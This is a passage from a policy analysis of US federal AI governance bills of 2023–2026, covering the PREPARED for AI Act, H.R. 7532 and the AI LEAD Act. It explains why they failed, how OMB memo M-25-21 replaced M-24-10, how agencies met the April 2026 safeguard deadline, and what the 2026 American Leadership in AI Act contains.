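The bill also included two voluntary pilot programs meant to make it easier for agencies to buy AI and other commercial technology. The first would let an agency buy technology in three stages, with contracts of up to $25 million. Competing companies would have up to a year to show that an idea worked and up to another year to try it on a small scale. The agency would then pay for full use of the successful ideas. The second pilot would cover research and prototypes, with contracts of up to $10 million. Both pilots would end five years after the necessary changes to the Federal Acquisition Regulation.

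These pilots account for most of the bill's estimated cost. The committee's report includes CBO's estimate that the bill would cost $86 million from 2025 to 2029, with $55 million for the commercial pilot and $22 million for the research pilot. The other $9 million was for writing policies and reports, and would have been the whole cost if no agency had used the pilots. CBO assumed that agencies would need two years to prepare and would then sign one new contract of the maximum size under each pilot every year.

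That $9 million looks low, as CBO's figure for the House bill did. The estimate has no separate line for testing or monitoring high-risk systems, which would probably take the most work. M-24-10 already required similar tests, which may explain the omission, but CBO does not say so.

### Supporters, opponents and the vote

The committee mainly argued that agencies buy AI from outside suppliers without knowing enough to judge whether it suits their purpose. Supporters made related points in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Peters and Tillis Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Ensure the Federal Government*. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology thought writing transparency and risk evaluation into law would help agencies make better purchases. Gisele Waters and Cari Miller of the AI Procurement Lab argued that federal purchasing traditionally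 emphasizes price, competition and innovation, which do not provide the oversight AI needs. IEEE-USA, an engineers' association, liked the role the bill gave technical standards.

The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's release after the July vote, *Committee Passes Peters and Tillis Bipartisan Bill to Ensure the Federal Government*, repeats the same statements word for word, so they do not show what these groups thought of the narrower text. IBM was new to the July list. Its executives praised the risk-based approach and thought that federal purchasing could set the standard for trustworthy AI. The narrower text may have helped win IBM's support, since it required suppliers to hand over less, but the company did not say so.

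Public objections from industry are hard to find. In November 2024, the software trade association SIIA posted a joint letter, *Group Letter to Congressional Leadership on AI Bills*, that listed the bill among Congress's "important steps" on AI risks.

The committee passed the amended bill by 8 votes to 3. Seven Democrats and Kyrsten Sinema, an independent, voted in favour. Republicans Paul, James Lankford of Oklahoma and Rick Scott of Florida voted against it, though they had let the July amendment through by unanimous consent. The committee's four other Republicans opposed the bill by proxy, but their votes did not count towards the result. Tillis, a Republican sponsor of the bill, did not sit on the committee.

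The committee's report gives no reasons for the votes against. Paul's complaints about the AI LEAD Act would apply to this bill too, because it would have written CAIOs into law, but neither Lankford nor Scott has an objection on record there.

### The memorandum and the three bills compared

H.R. 7532 and the PREPARED for AI Act cover the same subject but differ on almost every main point, although SIIA called H.R. 7532 the House counterpart of the act in its letter.

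| | M-24-10 | H.R. 7532 | S. 2293 (AI LEAD) | S. 4495 (PREPARED) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountable official | CAIO; board at large agencies | CIO | CAIO; board at large agencies | CAIO; board at large agencies |
| What triggers safeguards | Rights-impacting or safety-impacting AI | High-risk AI as OMB defines it, or AI that handles records on individuals | No common trigger; each CAIO sets risk levels | High-risk uses as the bill defines them |
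| Public disclosure | Inventory and plain-language descriptions | A charter for each covered system | Statement of principles | Inventory with risk levels; summaries of withheld uses |
| Notice and appeal | Notice of adverse decisions, human review and some opt-outs, for rights-impacting AI | Notice of AI-informed decisions; review independent of the AI | None | Plain-language notice for high-risk uses; no appeal |
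| Banned uses | None listed | None | None; each CAIO advises on uses to avoid | Three |
| Waivers | CAIO decides and reports to OMB | Agency head, for publication only, with OMB's approval | None | Agency head or deputy, for up to a year; OMB reviews |
| Outside review | OMB receives waivers | Inspectors general every two years; GAO periodically | GAO within two years | GAO on suppliers' documents within two years and on risk classification every year for five years |

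## Why did none of the bills pass, and what came after them?

The committees filed their written reports on the three bills 4.5 to 13.5 months after voting for them.

| Bill | Committee vote | Report filed | Days between | Days left in the Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (S. 2293) | 26 July 2023 | 10 September 2024 | 412 | 115 |
| H.R. 7532 | 7 March 2024 | 18 December 2024 | 286 | 16 |
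| PREPARED for AI Act (S. 4495) | 31 July 2024 | 16 December 2024 | 138 | 18 |

Each bill then went onto a calendar, the list of bills ready for a floor vote, and stayed there until the Congress ended on 3 January 2025. GovInfo (2024), the government's archive of official documents, lists no action on H.R. 7532 after the day its committee reported it. Congress Docket (2023), a bill-tracking site, lists none on the AI LEAD Act after 10 September.

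The late reports only partly explain why the bills did not pass. CBO published its cost estimate for H.R. 7532 on 25 March 2024, so waiting for it does not explain the nine months the committee took to file its report. House leaders could also have called a vote without a report by suspending the rules, which requires a two-thirds majority and is common for bills with wide support. The AI LEAD Act was on the Senate calendar for almost four months and got no vote either. Committees often file leftover reports at the end of a Congress, and the December dates suggest that staff were completing the record rather than preparing for a vote.

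### Who objected, and to what

Senator Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, blamed Senate Republicans for the failure of AI legislation in general. In a floor speech on 10 December, printed in the Congressional Record (2024), he said he and House Speaker Mike Johnson had agreed that committees should try to finish AI legislation by the end of the year. After the November elections, he said, Senate Republicans "chose to walk away from the bipartisan negotiations". He thanked Republicans Todd Young and Mike Rounds, and said a handful of others should not be able to stop the work.

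Schumer did not name any of the three bills. He also had a reason to blame the other party, since he set the Senate's agenda and had not called a vote on the AI LEAD Act. He did praise the PREPARED for AI Act on the floor the day after Peters and Tillis introduced it, in remarks published as Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks Supporting Bipartisan AI Legislation*.

Axios' *Capitol Hill's AI flops in review* (2024) reports that lawmakers had hoped to attach several AI measures to must-pass legislation, but Ted Cruz of Texas and a few other Senate Republicans refused to agree. Cruz saw the measures as an extension of the Biden administration's approach to regulation. At one committee meeting, he proposed replacing a bill on the US AI Safety Institute with a ten-year moratorium on Biden's AI executive order and anything similar, but no other senator supported him. Axios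 does not connect Cruz with Peters's bills. However, his complaint would fit the PREPARED for AI Act better than a bill on a testing institute, because much of the Act's structure came from a memorandum that OMB wrote under Biden's order.

The Senate passes most minor bills by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. In his June remarks, Schumer complained that one senator had blocked a bill on AI-generated pornography this way the night before. Seven Republicans on Peters's committee opposed the PREPARED for AI Act, counting proxy votes, and Rand Paul had fought the AI LEAD Act. Without unanimous consent, each bill would have needed days of floor time and 60 votes to end debate. Democrats held 51 seats, so they would have needed nine Republicans. Republican opposition is therefore the best-supported explanation for why the two Senate bills failed, although nobody counted votes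 in the full chamber.

It does not explain what happened to H.R. 7532, which a Republican chairman wrote and 17 Republicans on his committee supported. House leaders may have seen little point in voting on a bill that the Senate was unlikely to take up, but that is a guess.

The differences between the House and Senate bills probably mattered less, because they would have been decisive only in a final negotiation, which none of the bills reached. But they did leave leaders without an agreed text to put into a year-end package. The AI LEAD Act had no House companion until 14 June 2024, eleven months after its introduction, according to GovInfo's *AI Leadership to Enable Accountable Deployment (AI LEAD) Act*. The PREPARED for AI Act had none when the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, called for one in *Two Easy Ways for the Returning Senate to Make AI Safer*.

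OMB's memorandum M-24-10 may have made the bills seem less urgent, since agencies had to appoint chief AI officers and test risky systems anyway. The timing only weakly supports this. The AI LEAD Act had already gone eight months without a committee report when the memorandum was issued, and Peters got the PREPARED for AI Act through committee four months afterwards.

The November election gave opponents a reason to wait, because Republicans would soon control the Senate and the White House, and Donald Trump had promised to cancel Order 14110. *Activities of the Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs* (2025) lists Paul as the Senate committee's new chairman.

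### The defence bill

Neither of the earlier AI Acts became law as a separate bill. Congress put the 2020 Act into a year-end spending package and the 2022 Act into the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). Leaders consider both kinds of bill must-pass, so members try to attach smaller measures to them. The 2020 Act was well advanced by then, with a Senate committee report in June of that year and a House debate in September, according to GovInfo's *AI in Government Act*.

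The defence bill was again a possible route in 2024, and one of the few left, according to Axios' *The tech provisions in the Senate NDAA amendment package* (2024). Senators filed more than 1,000 amendments to their version, 36 of them on AI, according to Akin's *Senate Preps to Move NDAA with AI Provisions* (2024). In September the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee chose 93 amendments as a package for negotiations with the House. Akin's *Senate Leaders File NDAA Package with AI Provisions* (2024) lists the AI provisions in that package and in both chambers' bills, and none of the three bills is among them. If any of the 36 amendments contained text from Peters's bills, it did not make the package.

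Johnson and Schumer had been working on a deal to add an AI package to must-pass legislation after the election, but it did not materialise, according to Axios' *What's inside the FY25 NDAA for tech* (2024). The National Law Review's *Key Provisions on Artificial Intelligence in Fiscal Year 2025 NDAA* (2025) reported that the compromise text, released on 7 December, left out many AI bills. Peters's committee filed its report on the PREPARED for AI Act on 16 December. Congress passed the defence bill on 18 December, the same day that the House committee filed its report on H.R. 7532. According to Mintz's *Congress Passes Defense Bill with AI Provisions* (2024), the defence bill contained the first and probably the only AI provisions that the 118th Congress passed. Most of them started pilot programmes to help defence agencies adopt AI.

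### What replaced M-24-10

President Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. Three days later he signed Order 14179, which told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to revise its two AI memoranda. One of them, M-24-10, stayed in force until 3 April, when OMB replaced it with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. The new memorandum kept more of the old one than one might expect after a change of president.

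| Subject | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief AI officers | Every agency | Kept |
| AI governance boards | Large agencies | Kept |
| Inventories and compliance plans | Required | Kept |
| Risk categories | Rights-impacting and safety-impacting | One category, "high-impact" |
| Testing, impact assessment, monitoring, training, human oversight | Required | Kept |
| Human review or appeal | Required for rights-impacting AI | Kept for high-impact AI |
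| Unequal performance across groups | Separate duties to find and correct it | No separate duty |
| Notice of an adverse decision | Required for rights-impacting AI | Dropped |
| Choice of a human instead | Where practicable | Dropped |
| Consultation | People affected | End users and the public |
| Time to put safeguards in place | About eight months | One year |

The new category covers much the same uses as the two old ones. JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* describes the single label as simpler for agencies and narrower in focus. CAIOs could still waive a safeguard for a particular system on the same grounds as before. OMB newly exempted small, temporary pilots. It also newly required agencies to write a policy on generative AI, according to *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*.

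Most of the requirements OMB dropped had protected individuals. When a high-impact AI system contributes to a denial, the person affected should still be able to appeal, but the agency no longer has to tell them that AI was involved. Impact assessments must still consider civil rights, but agencies no longer have a specific duty to compare error rates across groups.

Part of the continuity comes from statute. OMB cited the 2020 and 2022 Acts and Order 14110 as the basis for M-24-10. M-25-21 cites the same two Acts but replaces Order 14110, which had been revoked, with Orders 13960 and 14179. The Acts require only the inventories and compliance plans, so OMB chose to keep the CAIOs, boards and safeguards.

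A companion memorandum on purchasing, M-25-22, replaced M-24-18. It tells agencies to avoid depending on one supplier and to favour American AI. It also tells them to stop suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without explicit consent. The PREPARED for AI Act would have required a similar contract term.

In December 2025 OMB issued M-26-04, which has no counterpart in any of the three bills. It carries out a presidential order against "woke AI" and requires contracts for large language models to include two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. GSA followed in autumn 2026 with a contract clause on AI. The PREPARED for AI Act would also have bound suppliers through contract terms, but Congress would have set those terms.

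### How agencies met the April 2026 deadline

M-25-21 gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to apply the safeguards to high-impact AI or stop using it. Their 2025 compliance plans suggested that results would vary. FedScoop found that most agencies adopted OMB's definition of high-impact AI, but some took many more steps than others to decide which systems met it. FedScoop then asked 28 agencies what they had done by the deadline (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*).

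The Department of Veterans Affairs had the most to do among the agencies whose figures FedScoop gave. It filled in all nine compliance fields in its public inventory for 90 high-impact uses, including tools that help doctors review colonoscopies. It retired four other uses or moved them back to pre-deployment. The Labor Department reported that it had paused or ended every use that did not comply. It now lists one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information from documents.

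Other agencies' statements matched their inventories less well. A NASA spokesperson said the agency's one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that the independent review was not complete and that monitoring rules were still in progress. The State Department retired one system and kept two, without saying how people could appeal. GSA said it had not needed to stop anything, but its inventory does not sort uses by risk.

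Some agencies reclassified AI systems as not high-impact, including two Microsoft Copilot tools at the Energy Department's Oak Ridge National Laboratory and a records system at the Environmental Protection Agency. These decisions may well be right, since a general office assistant is rarely the principal basis for a decision about someone's rights. But reclassifying a system also exempts it from the safeguards, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether an agency is correcting a mistake or avoiding the rules. The Energy Department also reported one of the few waivers, for a document search tool at Los Alamos that did not need one because the department had not classed it as high-impact.

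The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice and Homeland Security neither answered FedScoop nor posted updated inventories. They may have met the deadline without publishing the evidence. Homeland Security matters most here because its agents use Mobile Fortify, an app for photographing people and checking their identity against a biometric database. The department had been in a partial shutdown for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution did not accept that as an excuse, because officials had known the deadline for a year. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology pointed out that agencies had been working on similar safeguards since March 2024.

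The memorandum led some agencies to withdraw or document risky systems, even though no statute backed most of its terms. However, FedScoop could check only what agencies published, and an agency could fill in the inventory field on testing even if its test was poor.

### The AI LEAD text returns

Part of Peters's work reappeared in the House on 27 April 2026, when Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, both from California, introduced the *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026) (H.R. 8516). The bill acts on many recommendations of the House's bipartisan AI task force, which the two had led, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026). Nextgov's *Lieu and Obernolte introduce consolidated AI bill package* (2026) reported that it combines more than 20 earlier proposals, on subjects from research computing to deepfakes.

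Title III, Subtitle B is the AI LEAD Act under its full name, "AI Leadership to Enable Accountable Deployment". It matches the version that Peters's committee approved in 2023 on all the main points, including the 45-day deadline for naming CAIOs and the clause that ends the law after OMB issues a directive on AI leadership.

The sponsors made few changes to the text to reflect what had happened since. Agencies already have CAIOs and boards under M-25-21, so the subtitle would change little at first. It would stop OMB from abolishing the posts, but OMB could end that protection at any time by issuing the directive. Agencies would be asked to choose CAIOs from their full-time employees where practicable, and to give GAO a reason if they do not. This would not prevent a CAIO from holding a second post. GAO would have to include those reasons in a report "required under section 316(a)", but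 the GAO report is in section 315, and section 316 has no subsection (a).

Section 301, just before the AI LEAD text, could matter more because it would give agencies a source of technical rules other than OMB. It directs the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write minimum requirements for AI that agencies or their contractors use, and for managing its risks, except in national security systems. NIST must send each standard it judges ready to the Secretary of Commerce, who can make it binding on agencies under the law already used for computer security standards. But the section sets no deadline for the minimum requirements. NIST would also have to write standards for testing AI purchases within 90 days of completing a study, but the study has no deadline and depends on funding.

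H.R. 8516 has no governance charters like those in H.R. 7532. It also leaves out the PREPARED for AI Act's three bans and its rules for waivers and supplier documents.

The AI LEAD Act on CAIOs is easily confused with an unrelated bill of the same name (S. 2937), which Senator Richard Durbin introduced in the U.S. Senate on 29 September 2025. Durbin's bill concerns companies' liability for harm from AI products and went to the Judiciary Committee.

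Congress had also turned its attention to AI companies and state laws. In June, Roll Call (2026) reported on a bipartisan bill that would override state laws on AI model development for three years but still let states regulate how people use the models. Those provisions would not govern agencies' own AI.

### What expires in January 2027

The House referred H.R. 8516 to seven committees, and in September LegiScan's *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026) still listed it as pending in the first, the Science Committee. Three more Democrats had signed on, but no more Republicans. The defence bill is still the most likely route for a measure like this. According to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), last year's defence bill contained nearly two dozen AI provisions, but the ones the paper highlights concern the Pentagon.

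Any bill that has not become law when the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, as the three bills did two years earlier. The PREPARED for AI Act would then need new Senate sponsors, because neither Peters nor Tillis ran for re-election in 2026. During the next Congress, the 2022 Act's contract safeguards will lapse in December 2027 and its inventory requirement about two months later. Title III of H.R. 8516 would not extend either.
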